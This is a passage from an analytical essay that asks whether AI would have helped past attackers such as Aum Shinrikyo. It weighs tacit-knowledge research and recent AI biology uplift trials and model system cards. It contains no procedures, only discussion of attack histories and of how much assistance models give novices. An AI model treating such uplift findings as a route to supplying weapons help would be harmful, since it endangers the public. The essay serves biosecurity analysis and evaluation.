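Mouton and colleagues choose missing knowledge. Their sentence is about an attack on the Tokyo subway with a toxin, which they say failed because the cult didn't understand the bacterium. The cult did attack a subway station with its supposed toxin in 1993, so the sentence has a basis in fact. But readers who have heard only of the 1995 attack could easily conclude that it was biological and that it failed. (The US Justice Department's library makes a similar mistake when its catalogue describes Rosenau's article on the biological programme as a study of the nerve-agent attack.)

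The first source in the endnote to Mouton and colleagues' sentence concerns the anthrax release of 1993, a different attempt with a different agent. In the same endnote, they recommend Danzig and colleagues' study, which covers the rival explanations that the sentence omits. If the cult had understood the bacterium better but nothing else had changed, it would still have been secretive and hierarchical, and its material would probably still have been unsuitable. Another of the report's endnotes fits the record better. It repeats the computer scientist Andrew Ng's point that planning to win an Olympic medal is very different from winning one.

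Sandbrink also attributes the failure of Aum's toxin programme to missing knowledge, but allows for other causes. Sandbrink claims only that AI would have given Aum helpful information, which would be true even if every other obstacle had remained. Of the published claims about Aum, this one fits the record best, mainly because it is so limited.

The claim about the anthrax programme has weaker support. Here Sandbrink chooses practical skill as the explanation and calls Endo's failure at one laboratory step "a key reason" why the programme failed. Sandbrink states this as fact, but Danzig and colleagues offer it as informed speculation. They infer from former members' accounts and other information that the cult was attempting this step. According to Bleek, there is no concrete evidence that the cult had everything the attempt required. An AI assistant can help with an experiment only if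 somebody can carry it out. Bleek also sees obstacles after this step, though Sandbrink's claim covers only success at the step itself.

In a footnote, Amodei names two causes, expertise and resources. The first fits the evidence, but the second is hard to reconcile with the cult's hundreds of millions of dollars, land and workforce, unless by resources he means something narrower than money and facilities. The footnote doesn't mention unsuitable material, secrecy, leadership or the police.

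The footnote also doesn't match the sentence it supports. Amodei writes that Aum did not use a contagious agent because it could not make or obtain one. His evidence, given in the footnote, is that Endo tried to produce anthrax and Ebola. Anthrax doesn't normally spread from person to person. Ebola does, but Bleek writes that the cult only "dabbled" with agents other than its toxin and anthrax. On this record, Aum failed with two agents that were not contagious. We can reasonably infer that a contagious agent would also have been too difficult for the cult, but not that difficulty was why it never used one.

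Transformer's suggestion that the cult might not have "fumbled" its nerve-agent release is about the chemical programme, which is a better candidate for a single change than the biological programmes. By 1995, Aum already had a chemical weapon that could kill, so fewer obstacles remained. Danzig and colleagues agree that the cult found it difficult to disseminate its agents. But they also found that anticipated police action disrupted its work, so haste may explain the failure instead, and advice from a chatbot doesn't give a group more time. The evidence supports little more than Transformer's "maybe".

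Hendrycks and colleagues describe the subway attack as the work of a group with limited expertise. Danzig and colleagues reached nearly the opposite view, that the chemical programme was more capable than the attack suggested. If Danzig and colleagues are right, a similar group today would need considerable ability of its own before AI gave it any help, and the attack is a weaker example of what unskilled people can do. Hendrycks and colleagues were not trying to explain Aum's failures, so they had little reason to consider rival explanations.

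Only Marshall and Juelich, in their reply to the sceptics, give much weight to both the cult's missing knowledge and its organisation. Their explanation fits the record better than one based on a single cause, but it also makes it harder to attribute the different outcome they imagine to AI alone.

### The opposite lesson

Writers disagreed about what the Aum case showed long before anyone connected it with AI. In *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Muir (1999) took the subway attack as evidence that private groups can make chemical and biological agents. Rosenau (2001) concluded from Aum's biological failures that a mass-casualty attack is much harder than people often claim. The *CBRN Annotated Bib*, a guide to the literature on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear terrorism, notes that both people who discount the threat and their opponents cite Aum. According to a former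 member, Asahara himself concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

The journalist Peter Bergen takes the sceptical view in *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (CTC Sentinel, September 2026). He writes that Aum had hundreds of millions of dollars and recruited some of Japan's most talented people, yet killed "only the relatively small number of 13 people" when it released a nerve agent in a crowded, enclosed subway. He concludes that even terrorists with money and scientific knowledge failed to build true weapons of mass destruction, and that the Bush administration might have worried less about al-Qaeda if it had known this history better.

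This is also a causal claim. It implies that Aum did badly because the task was difficult, and that another group with the same advantages would have done about as badly. Bergen doesn't discuss rival explanations such as Asahara's hierarchy, the secrecy or the fear of raids, any of which could have made Aum do worse than a better-run group with the same money. Bleek thinks the cult's struggles had as much to do with its bungling as with the difficulty of biological weapons, and warns that future groups may be less inept.

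Bergen's choice of facts also makes the cult look weaker than it was. He gives the death toll from the subway attack but leaves out the injured, who numbered at least a thousand by most counts. He doesn't mention Matsumoto, where the cult had already killed people the year before. More surprisingly, he leaves out the biological programmes, which produced no known human casualties despite years of work and would have helped his case much more than the subway attack does.

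Unlike the rewrites, his argument doesn't depend on Aum alone. He adds al-Qaeda in Iraq, whose chemical bombs killed people only through the blast, and several would-be poisoners who never used their weapons. The Islamic State is the best comparison because it had about 30,000 fighters and once ruled more people than live in New York City, but its chemical weapons were crude. These groups had different leaders and different problems, so bad luck or one eccentric guru can't explain all the failures. Together they are better evidence than Aum alone that such weapons were hard to make before AI.

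Danzig and colleagues looked at much the same failures and were less reassured. They thought early failures may be a warning, because Aum kept trying until something worked. "Aum found paths to WMD, and other terrorists are likely to do the same," they write in a passage quoted by Fox News. This argument also generalises from one group. Aum could survive years of mistakes because it was rich and the police left it mostly alone. A poorer or more closely watched group might not get a second attempt.

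Bergen doesn't expect the old pattern to last. He argues that AI and synthetic biology will probably let terrorists create pathogens in a way that earlier groups could not, partly because many terrorists are well educated. This is hard to reconcile with his reading of Aum. If scientific training and a fortune were not enough for the cult, AI has to supply something other than general scientific training. Bergen's best candidate is the ability to design new organisms, and he cites a Stanford program that designed 16 new viruses, none of them dangerous to people. But he adds that such work is still highly complex and needs special laboratories. He is also alarmed because the warnings now come from leaders of the AI industry and not from politicians. That is a reason to take the warnings seriously, but it isn't evidence about which of Aum's obstacles AI would remove.

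## Was missing knowledge what held past attackers back?

Most rewrites rely on the premise that past attackers failed because they lacked information that AI can supply. *Dark Speculation* (2025) attributes a general version of this premise to Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of AI. The premise resembles Amodei's argument that the same person rarely has both ability and motive, and that AI could supply the ability.

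*Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* describes a fear that predates chatbots, called "de-skilling", in which advances in genetic engineering would let people outside professional laboratories do work that had needed specialists. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, notes that people have made similar predictions about each new technology since the 1980s. That record is a good reason to ask what past attackers were missing, and whether anyone could have put it into words. It doesn't refute the latest prediction, because a chatbot can answer questions and earlier tools could not.

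### Knowledge that is hard to write down

The sociologist Harry Collins began studying tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain by doing, when he followed scientists trying to build a new kind of laser. He recalls in Physics Today's *Q&A* that everyone who worked only from published articles failed. They built something that looked like a laser but didn't work because one wire was too long. Scientists who had visited a working laboratory built a frame that kept the wire short. Those who had only a circuit diagram put a heavy component on the bench, which required a longer wire. The diagram was correct but didn't show that the wire's length mattered.

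Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, separates three kinds of knowledge that people tend to confuse. Relational tacit knowledge is unwritten only for incidental reasons, such as someone keeping a secret or not realising what a learner needs to hear. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as riding a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge is the judgement people acquire by living in a society. Collins's example is a master baker. A machine could do much of the baker's work, but it could not judge how imperfect a loaf can be and still be acceptable.

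Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds communal knowledge, which a team creates by working together and which no single member fully has. It tends to disappear when the team breaks up.

| Kind of knowledge | Example from a bakery | Could text convey it? |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | This oven runs hot, but nobody has mentioned it | Yes, once someone thinks to write it down |
| Somatic | Kneading dough until it feels right | Partly, but the reader still has to practise |
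| Collective | Knowing which loaves are good enough to sell | Not in any way Collins can foresee |
| Communal | A night shift that runs smoothly without instructions | Only the parts that members know they know |

Collins thinks that people could in principle put somatic knowledge into words. But a complete description of cycling would not teach anyone to ride a bicycle, so it matters whether a reader could learn a skill from text, not just whether someone could write it down. He also notes that the different kinds of knowledge usually occur together and feel the same to the learner. The record of a failed attack may therefore show that a group couldn't get something to work, but not whether it lacked a fact, practical skill or a good team.

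A chatbot is most likely to help with relational knowledge. It might have warned the laser builders about the wire if anyone had published the point, or if the builders had described their set-up in enough detail. Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014), in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, make a similar distinction between weak tacit knowledge, which people can sometimes make explicit, and stronger forms that require trial and error or something like an apprenticeship. They criticise a background paper for the Biological Weapons Convention for suggesting that websites and kits were making tacit knowledge in general easier to pass on.

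Even researchers who stress tacit knowledge accept that technology can reduce its importance. Revill and Jefferson (2014), in *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime*, conclude that information technology has already eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge, but that ignoring the rest distorts threat assessments. The dispute is therefore about how much of a barrier tacit knowledge still is, and for which attackers.

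### The case for skill and organisation

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has made the fullest case that past programmes had more serious problems than missing information. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), she argues that gathering the relevant information and expertise does not guarantee success, because a programme also depends on how its leaders organise the work and manage people. Secrecy makes this harder, since scientists learn from each other and a covert programme has to limit what they share. Her 2014 book of the same name develops the argument through five cases: the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African state programmes, and Aum Shinrikyo.

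Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's best example in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* comes from the Soviet Union. One institute designed a weapon and sent detailed protocols and samples to a production site in Kazakhstan, but the site still took five years to produce it. Its staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only after a team from the institute came to work beside them, and adapting the process to local conditions then took three more years.

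This is better evidence than most single cases because it includes a comparison. The staff had the documents both before and after the visit, so the documents can't explain the improvement. A lack of samples or state support can't explain the delay either. The case is less informative about small groups, which wouldn't need to meet military requirements or produce on an industrial scale. The site eventually succeeded, so the missing skill caused a long delay rather than a permanent failure.

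In the same *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs* article, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley applies the argument to AI. Experiments have found critical errors in AI-written protocols, and a novice would not recognise them. Even perfect instructions don't give the reader laboratory skills, or the judgement to adapt a procedure to different equipment and conditions. She expects AI to be more useful to experts, though they too would have to check its suggestions in the laboratory.

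The point about errors will matter less as models improve, because someone who can't check advice doesn't need to if the advice is right. The point about skill is harder to answer. A chatbot can suggest adjustments if users tell it what is going wrong, but beginners often don't know what to report, just as someone who has never handled good dough can't tell the chatbot that theirs feels wrong.

Sympathetic readers also objected to her book. In Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, the political scientist Jacques Hymans complains that the book never clearly defines success. He mentions an accidental release from a Soviet facility in 1979 that might have killed tens of thousands of people had the weather been different. A programme that could do this by accident had overcome many barriers, even if its generals had no usable weapon. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that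 a footnote defines a working weapon as one that can cause mass casualties when delivered, and that the material released in 1979 was still under development.

Hymans also asks how the Soviet programme achieved anything if its organisation was as bad as the book describes. The book's author replies that some directors and politicians managed to work around the system. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any result would fit if bad organisation explains the failures and unusually able managers explain the successes. Another reviewer, Alexander Montgomery, notes that a programme with so many problems is a poor test of whether genetic engineering could produce new weapons. It is an equally poor test of whether better information could have helped.

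### The Norwegian who worked alone

Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments understate the danger of AI, partly because these assessments rest on the assumption that biological weapons require tacit knowledge. The argument appears in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, an earlier version of their RAND paper.

According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia writer, Brent and McKelvey define tacit knowledge as knowledge relevant to a technical project that people can't easily articulate. Under this definition, it stops being tacit once someone puts it into words. They then divide it into separate capabilities and argue that AI models may be able to give guidance on each. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that treating tacit knowledge as a set of unwritten tips leaves out its other forms. Brent and McKelvey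 are right that people may call something tacit simply because nobody has tried to describe it. But no definition can settle whether a beginner could do the work after reading the description.

Their main historical evidence is the Norwegian extremist. He had no formal scientific training, but he taught himself from online sources and carried out a demanding chemical project alone, from the first idea to the attack in 2011. His case shows that difficult technical work does not always require a teacher or a team.

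One success can refute the claim that something is impossible, but not the weaker claim that most people who try will fail. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley comes close to the stronger claim when she writes that passing on personal knowledge "requires direct, prolonged side-by-side work". Suppose a magazine prints a letter from a beginner who made perfect croissants from a book. Readers can't tell from the letter how many other beginners tried the recipe, so the success rate could be one in two or one in a thousand.

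The case is also weaker evidence against the need for tacit knowledge than it first seems. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, the Norwegian's notes show that following written instructions was not enough. He repeatedly had to choose between alternatives, deal with practical constraints and solve unexpected problems, which is how people acquire tacit knowledge without a teacher. His success therefore suggests that a determined person can sometimes gain the necessary skill alone, not that no skill was needed.

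### Does success in chemistry carry over to biology?

Brent and McKelvey need a principle that covers both fields to apply the Norwegian case to biological weapons. One candidate is that motivated people can turn good written sources into working results. Tetlock and Belkin's criterion of projectability requires checking this principle against other cases, and two of them count against it. The Soviet production staff had extensive protocols but still needed help from the people who wrote them, and Aum's lead scientist reportedly failed at a step that his written protocols covered.

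One explanation is Danzig's point about Aum, that biological weapons take more hands-on skill than chemical ones. If he is right, the Norwegian's success is consistent with the Soviet difficulties but provides little evidence about biological weapons.

Brent and McKelvey answer that the Norwegian's chemistry was easily more complex than the laboratory manipulations used in work with animal viruses. Even if this is true, complexity is only one source of difficulty. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons* stresses that living organisms evolve and are sensitive to handling, so they can behave unpredictably at every stage. Success at complex chemistry therefore doesn't show that a person can work with living organisms.

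But the line between the two sciences isn't sharp. Marris and colleagues point out that Michael Polanyi, the chemist and philosopher who made the idea of tacit knowledge famous, thought it was part of all scientific research. Collins has found it even in the use of bread machines that come with a manual, and his laser case came from physics. It's reasonable to conclude that fields differ in how much tacit knowledge they need and how easily people can acquire it alone, but one chemical case can't measure that difference.

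Brent and McKelvey questioned three AI models from 2024 about a laboratory task with a known virus and judged the guidance accurate. They also reviewed earlier efforts to document such work in writing. This evidence supports their claim that models can describe the task, and newer models are much more capable. But the dialogues, like OpenAI's tests of laboratory knowledge, involved no novices, and the task was only one part of making a weapon. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley criticises assessments that stop at this early stage, because later stages need other skills and somebody has to make all the stages work together.

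The Norwegian's case is also hard to use as evidence for AI uplift because the easier it was to succeed from written sources, the less room there was for AI to help. If 90 beginners in 100 can already bake a loaf from a book, a chatbot can add at most ten. If only five succeed because handling the dough takes practice, a chatbot may add hardly any. Uplift is greatest between these extremes, where people fail because they can't easily find advice that they could use. Brent and McKelvey's broader claim fits this middle case, since they expect AI to increase the number of people who can do complicated biological work. But the Norwegian could already do the chemistry, and his case doesn't show how many other people are nearly able to.

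### When knowledge was not the obstacle

In some cases, attackers already had the knowledge they needed. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people and infected 17 others, as a historical precedent for an AI-assisted attack. The paper describes a perpetrator with advanced equipment and specialist knowledge, then raises the concern that AI could let people with less of both carry out similar attacks.

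If investigators were right to attribute the anthrax letters to Bruce Ivins, who worked for the US Department of Defense, the attacker would have learned little from a chatbot. The case shows what an expert with a professional laboratory could do, but Ivins had more than knowledge. He also had equipment, years of practice and a job that gave him access to dangerous material. An author who imagines a novice doing the same with AI has to give the novice these advantages too. Marris and colleagues draw a different lesson, that policies aimed at keeping outsiders away from dangerous biology would not have stopped him.

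Knowledge wasn't the main barrier either for the Rajneeshees, a religious group in Oregon that contaminated salad bars with salmonella in 1984. Their method was crude, but they wanted only to cause illness in one area, and they did. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley left them out of her book because their attack did not meet her definition of a weapon. That is legitimate for a study of mass-casualty weapons, but it excludes a group that succeeded with little expertise. Her definition may also exclude the 2001 letters.

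Other groups may have had little reason to acquire the knowledge. Philip Egert, another reviewer in Eden and colleagues, argues that large terrorist organisations weigh the time, cost and certainty of different weapons and may prefer a simple one they know will work. More information would change that decision only if it made a more difficult weapon competitive with the simple one.

A recent Indian case doesn't show whether knowledge would have been enough, because police intervened first. In November 2025, the Anti-Terrorism Squad of the state of Gujarat uncovered an alleged plot by a medical doctor and two accomplices to poison people with a toxin. Alexe (2026), in *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface*, relays an assessment that the doctor had used ordinary search engines and at least one AI chatbot for research. Investigators concluded that he had not yet succeeded in making the toxin.

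Unlike every rewritten incident, this case involves a real suspect who apparently did use AI, but we still can't tell from it how much uplift he got. The doctor might have got equally far with search engines alone, or he might have succeeded with a few more months. His medical degree didn't make him a specialist in toxins, just as Endo's training in virology didn't make him a bacteriologist. The only fairly clear conclusion is that having a chatbot didn't keep him from being caught.

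### How the choice of case decides the answer

| Case | What it suggests if taken alone | Why it may not generalise |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet production site | Documents are not enough without experienced colleagues | Military production on a large scale |
| Norwegian extremist | One person can learn enough from written sources | A single success, in chemistry |
| Anthrax letters of 2001 | Expertise and access make an attack possible | A professional with a government laboratory |
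| Rajneeshees | A group needs little expertise | A crude attack with a limited aim |
| Gujarat plot | Police can stop a trained suspect who has AI | Allegations only, and an unfinished attempt |

A writer can support almost any position by choosing which cases to cite. Brent and McKelvey choose a lone success and conclude that experts overrate tacit knowledge. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studies large programmes and concludes that organisation and experience are essential. That is less surprising given that her cases include states that had whole networks of institutes to coordinate. She acknowledges that even Aum, her only terrorist case, "operated more like a state than most terrorist groups" because of its resources and stable surroundings. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes the use of biological weapons by violent non-state actors as basic so far and gives the salad bar poisonings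 as its example. The 2001 anthrax letters would have given a different impression, though a government scientist acting alone does not fit the category neatly.

Looking at more cases helps but doesn't remove the problem. Alexe cites more than 40 plots and incidents since the late 1970s involving the toxin ricin, none of which caused mass casualties, generally because the perpetrators made only crude preparations. Unlike a single dramatic success, this record suggests that lack of ability was a common obstacle, but it doesn't show whether better instructions would have overcome it. The perpetrators could have lacked information, practice or patience, and the crude results would look much the same in each case.

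Even a complete list of attacks and plots would leave out people who want to cause harm but give up at the start because the task looks impossible. These people matter most to Karnofsky's version of the principle. If there are many of them, AI could increase the number of attempts even if it would not have changed the result of any attack on the list. But the list would look the same if there were few of them, perhaps because most violent people prefer simpler weapons.

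## Can the assumptions behind a rewrite be tested?

Researchers can't directly test whether Aum would have done better with a chatbot, but the claim that it would have relies on a general principle about how AI helps people, which they can test today. If AI would have turned a past failure into a success, it should also turn some present-day failures into successes, in tasks that researchers can observe. This test applies the criterion of projectability, which is whether a principle's predictions hold up in other real cases.

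Rewrites tend to treat AI help as one thing. Uplift trials in 2025 and 2026 tested AI help with specific kinds of task, such as answering questions, writing plans or doing laboratory work, and their results differ enormously.

### Good answers and failed experiments

The largest effect comes from computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments on difficult biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. People with access to several AI models from 2025 were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had attempted four of the eight problem sets without AI, and the novices with AI beat them on three.

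Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this kind of help carries over to a real laboratory. Most of them work at Active Site, a non-profit. They recruited 153 people, mainly undergraduates, with hardly any laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks or told them which materials they needed. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that companies normally use to block dangerous requests.

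Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

The tasks are a likely explanation for why Zhang and colleagues found so much more uplift. Better models can't explain it, because both teams used models of about the same age. Chatbots helped the imaginary bakers write a recipe more reliably than bake a loaf, and something similar seems to have happened here. In a post for METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, one of the trial's organisers recalls that OpenAI's o3 model had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Evidently, a beginner can still fail even when a model gives them better answers than an expert would.

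The participants' conversations with the models suggest some reasons. The models gave them usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often supplied wrong details for a task that involved DNA sequences. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but it's less clear that they can replace watching someone else do the work. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

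### How much the laboratory trial rules out

Four people finished with AI and five without, which is weak evidence that AI made no difference. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the rate by three quarters and also with AI more than doubling it. If AI really raised the rate by about a third, which is close to the estimate for the core tasks from one of Hong and colleagues' statistical models, about seven people in the AI group would finish on average, compared with five in the other group. Chance can easily hide a difference that small in any one trial.

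Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. When Hong and colleagues broke the laboratory work into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of them. They also pooled data from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies a beginner's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is exploratory.

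The upper end of that interval matters most for rewrites because it makes a fivefold improvement look very unlikely for beginners using mid-2025 models. Vaccaro and colleagues want safety studies to be able to detect an effect of that size. Those models are more than a year old, so the trial doesn't rule out a fivefold effect for current ones.

Sandbrink wrote that Aum's lead scientist might have succeeded at one laboratory step with an AI assistant. The trial gives this some support, because people with AI tended to get further. It gives much less support to the claim that a whole programme would have worked. Neither conclusion applies directly to Aum, because its lead scientist was a trained virologist rather than a beginner.

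Zhang and colleagues provide stronger support for Sandbrink's other claim about Aum, that a chatbot could have supplied helpful information. But their participants received written questions, while Aum's scientist may not have known there was anything to ask.

Zhang and colleagues also found that AI models working alone often did better than novices using them. The novices had good advice available but didn't make full use of it. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend testing people alone, AI alone and the two together. Sandbrink was testing AI alone when he checked that ChatGPT could explain the point Aum's scientist had missed, and a model alone can score higher than a person who relies on it.

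### Better plans

Planning falls between answering questions and laboratory work, and it is closer to what most people have in mind when they imagine giving a past group an AI adviser. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) compares earlier studies and reports that, in a 2025 Anthropic trial, access to a model produced a 2.53-fold improvement in planning how to acquire biological weapons. Zhang and colleagues report that this result contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. They also criticize earlier trials as extremely small, with as few as eight to ten participants.

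Mouton and colleagues had found no significant difference between plans written with and without the chatbots of 2023. AI may well have become a much better planner in two years, but the two trials used different tasks and scoring, so comparing them can't show how much of the change in results came from the models.

Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, ran a far larger trial. They asked 527 people with limited technical education to write plans for invented chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, using either a search engine or a new AI model. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones involved AI. The researchers counted an improvement as "material" only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scoring range. It also had to appear both when people used AI from the start and when they used it to revise a plan they had already written.

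Only the radiological plans met this standard. The biological plans, which matter most for rewrites about Aum's failed programmes, showed the least uplift. Amazon then added safeguards, and the model no longer exceeded the threshold when the researchers repeated the test.

The standard is demanding, so a plan could improve without meeting it. In the chemical field, AI improved the operational side of revised plans but not their science. Gupta and colleagues also used a strict statistical correction because they made many comparisons. The correction protects against false alarms, but Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety researchers should worry more about missing a real danger and should report the uncorrected results as well.

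The distinction between starting and revising matters when rewriting past incidents. Aum's anthrax programme was already under way when its lead scientist failed at the step Sandbrink describes, so an AI assistant would have been helping with work in progress. It is a different claim to say that the cult could have used AI to choose and design its programme from the beginning. Gupta and colleagues found that the two kinds of help can have opposite effects even in the same field, so a rewrite that gives Aum a chatbot is incomplete until it specifies when the cult starts using it.

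All these trials are limited by their reliance on counterfactual estimates, as are the rewrites they might be used to support. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts had to judge what would have happened if somebody had, for example by giving a plan a 20% chance of success. However, the plans are written down, so other experts can examine them too.

### Why the ratios don't form a scale

A trial can also compare two AI models. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026, describes a study of whether novices planned better with a new model, Beam, than with an existing one, Kimi K3. Nine of the ten people who used Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten who used Kimi K3. The difference was not statistically significant.

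This comparison makes sense for a company deciding whether to release a model, because people who want help can already use the older one. But it can't support a rewrite, because both groups had AI. The study would give the same result whether both models helped equally or neither helped at all.

| Trial | Comparison | What researchers judged | Result | Closest claim in a rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
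| Zhang and colleagues | AI or internet only | Answers to biology problems | 4.16 times as accurate | AI would have given the group useful information |
| Anthropic, 2025 | With or without a model | Plans | 2.53-fold improvement | AI would have improved the group's plan |
| Gupta and colleagues | AI or search engine | Plans | Material uplift in one field of four | AI would have improved the group's plan |
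| *Beam Model Technical Report* | One AI model or another | Plans | No significant difference | None |
| Hong and colleagues | AI and internet, or internet only | Laboratory work | 5.2% finished, compared with 6.6% | AI would have helped the group get a working result |

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the uplift ratio partly because it has no units, which lets researchers compare results across different tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, instead warns against comparing estimates from written tests directly with estimates from laboratories.

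The review's argument is stronger. In the cell-growing task, 55.3% of people succeeded without AI, so even if everyone with AI had succeeded, the ratio of success rates would have been at most 1 ÷ 0.553, or about 1.8. The actual ratio was 1.25. A fourfold uplift like the one Zhang and colleagues found was impossible in that task, however good the AI was. Because the ratio depends on the task's difficulty as well as the AI's usefulness, a writer who applies the biggest ratio in the table to Aum would be assuming that Aum's work was as difficult as the tested task.

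### What changed in the second half of 2026

Companies expressed more concern in their assessments during 2026, though they based these more on judgement than on comparisons with people who have no AI. In August, OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna to free and paying ChatGPT users and treated them as High capability in biology and chemistry. In September, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to cause a catastrophe, but it applied the stronger protections anyway. Anthropic thought the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 gave only limited uplift to people who otherwise lacked the ability, again with some uncertainty.

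These decisions don't contradict the laboratory trial, because they concern newer models and because taking a precaution requires less evidence than concluding that beginners succeed.

Attention has also shifted towards people who already have some training. In June, Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that the model without safeguards could give significant uplift to well-resourced actors. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked specialists to rate the model's help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple search) to 4 (insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two of the chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third rated it 0.

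In the exercise most relevant to Aum, Anthropic and a partner organisation paired PhD biologists with people skilled at using AI and gave the teams 16 hours to work out how to protect crops from an imaginary disease. Two teams included plant-disease specialists and three had only general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists.

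Aum's lead scientist, a virologist trying to work with bacteria, was also a trained biologist outside his field. If AI can bring such a person close to a specialist's level, the rewrite is more plausible than the trials with beginners suggest. But the teams only wrote plans, and they had expert help in using the model. The specialists also noticed a technical drawback the model had not mentioned. In related tests, Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward. A scientist with the wrong specialty might also have carried such errors forward.

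### "Impossible without the model"

Seven of the nine participants in the crop exercise said the task would have been impossible without Mythos 5.1. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes similar figures from Anthropic for the model's successor, Claude Mythos 5.2. In one exercise 13 of 16 participants, and in another 14 of 16, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions.

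These statements are small rewrites, in which participants who had done the work with AI imagined doing it without. They were better placed to judge than someone writing about 1995, because they knew their own abilities and had just done the task. But every team in the crop exercise used the model, so nobody could check the participants' answers against a team that had tried without it.

Hong and colleagues' trial gives a reason to be careful with such opinions. Between the second week and the last, participants who had only the internet became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while those who had AI became less convinced that it was helping. Writers of rewrites are like the first group, since they imagine help that the people in the story never had.

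The time limit also matters, because someone who correctly judges a task impossible in 16 hours without AI may still be able to do it in a month. Aum worked on its weapons for about five years, so saving two weeks on a plan would probably have made little difference to its biological programmes. Speed could have mattered more in March 1995, when the cult was expecting a police raid, but writing a plan was only part of what it had to do in the time left.

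Mowshowitz adds that no report in the exercises scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The participants may have been right that they needed AI to produce their plans, even though the graders doubted the plans would work.

### What trials can miss

Paskov and colleagues identified nine problems with uplift trials. They consider only one specific to language models, which is that the model being tested can change during the study. A drug normally stays the same throughout a trial, but Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 halfway through Zhang and colleagues' data collection. The researchers gave participants access to the new model, and 11% used it, with no significant effect on the results.

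Trials also become outdated, because they take months to plan and run, and new models may appear every few weeks. Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring uplift occasionally and using a model's benchmark scores to estimate it in between. But benchmark scores improved long before novices did much better in the laboratory, so a formula based on uplift in written tasks could exaggerate uplift in physical ones. Researchers would need repeated laboratory trials to check whether it does.

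The baseline also changes. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the internet group's computers, but four of the 76 people still reported using AI occasionally to help study. If control groups like this become too hard to maintain, researchers may compare new models with older ones, as the Beam study did, and their results will become less and less relevant to the 1990s. Even the 2025 internet group had online videos that Aum did not, so the ratio of 1.42 isn't an estimate for Aum.

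Trial participants may also differ from attackers in ways that affect the estimate. Hong and colleagues' participants worked alone, whereas Aum had a team. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, lone actors mainly gain information and troubleshooting help from AI, and their lack of expertise still holds them back. Organised groups can do more with the same information because they can pool skills and equipment. This suggests that the trial could understate how much AI would have helped Aum. But Aum's secrecy limited how much its members shared, so it may have worked less like a team than its size implies.

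An average can also hide a large benefit to a few people. Suppose AI makes no difference to 99 people in 100 but turns the remaining one into a competent laboratory worker. A random group of 77 has a 46% chance of including no such person (0.99⁷⁷), and if it includes one, the group's success rate rises by little more than one percentage point. No trial of this size could reliably detect that effect. The effect would matter for a claim like Amodei's about what happens when everyone has access to AI, but it matters less for a rewrite about a particular group, because the author would need some reason to think the group included such a person.

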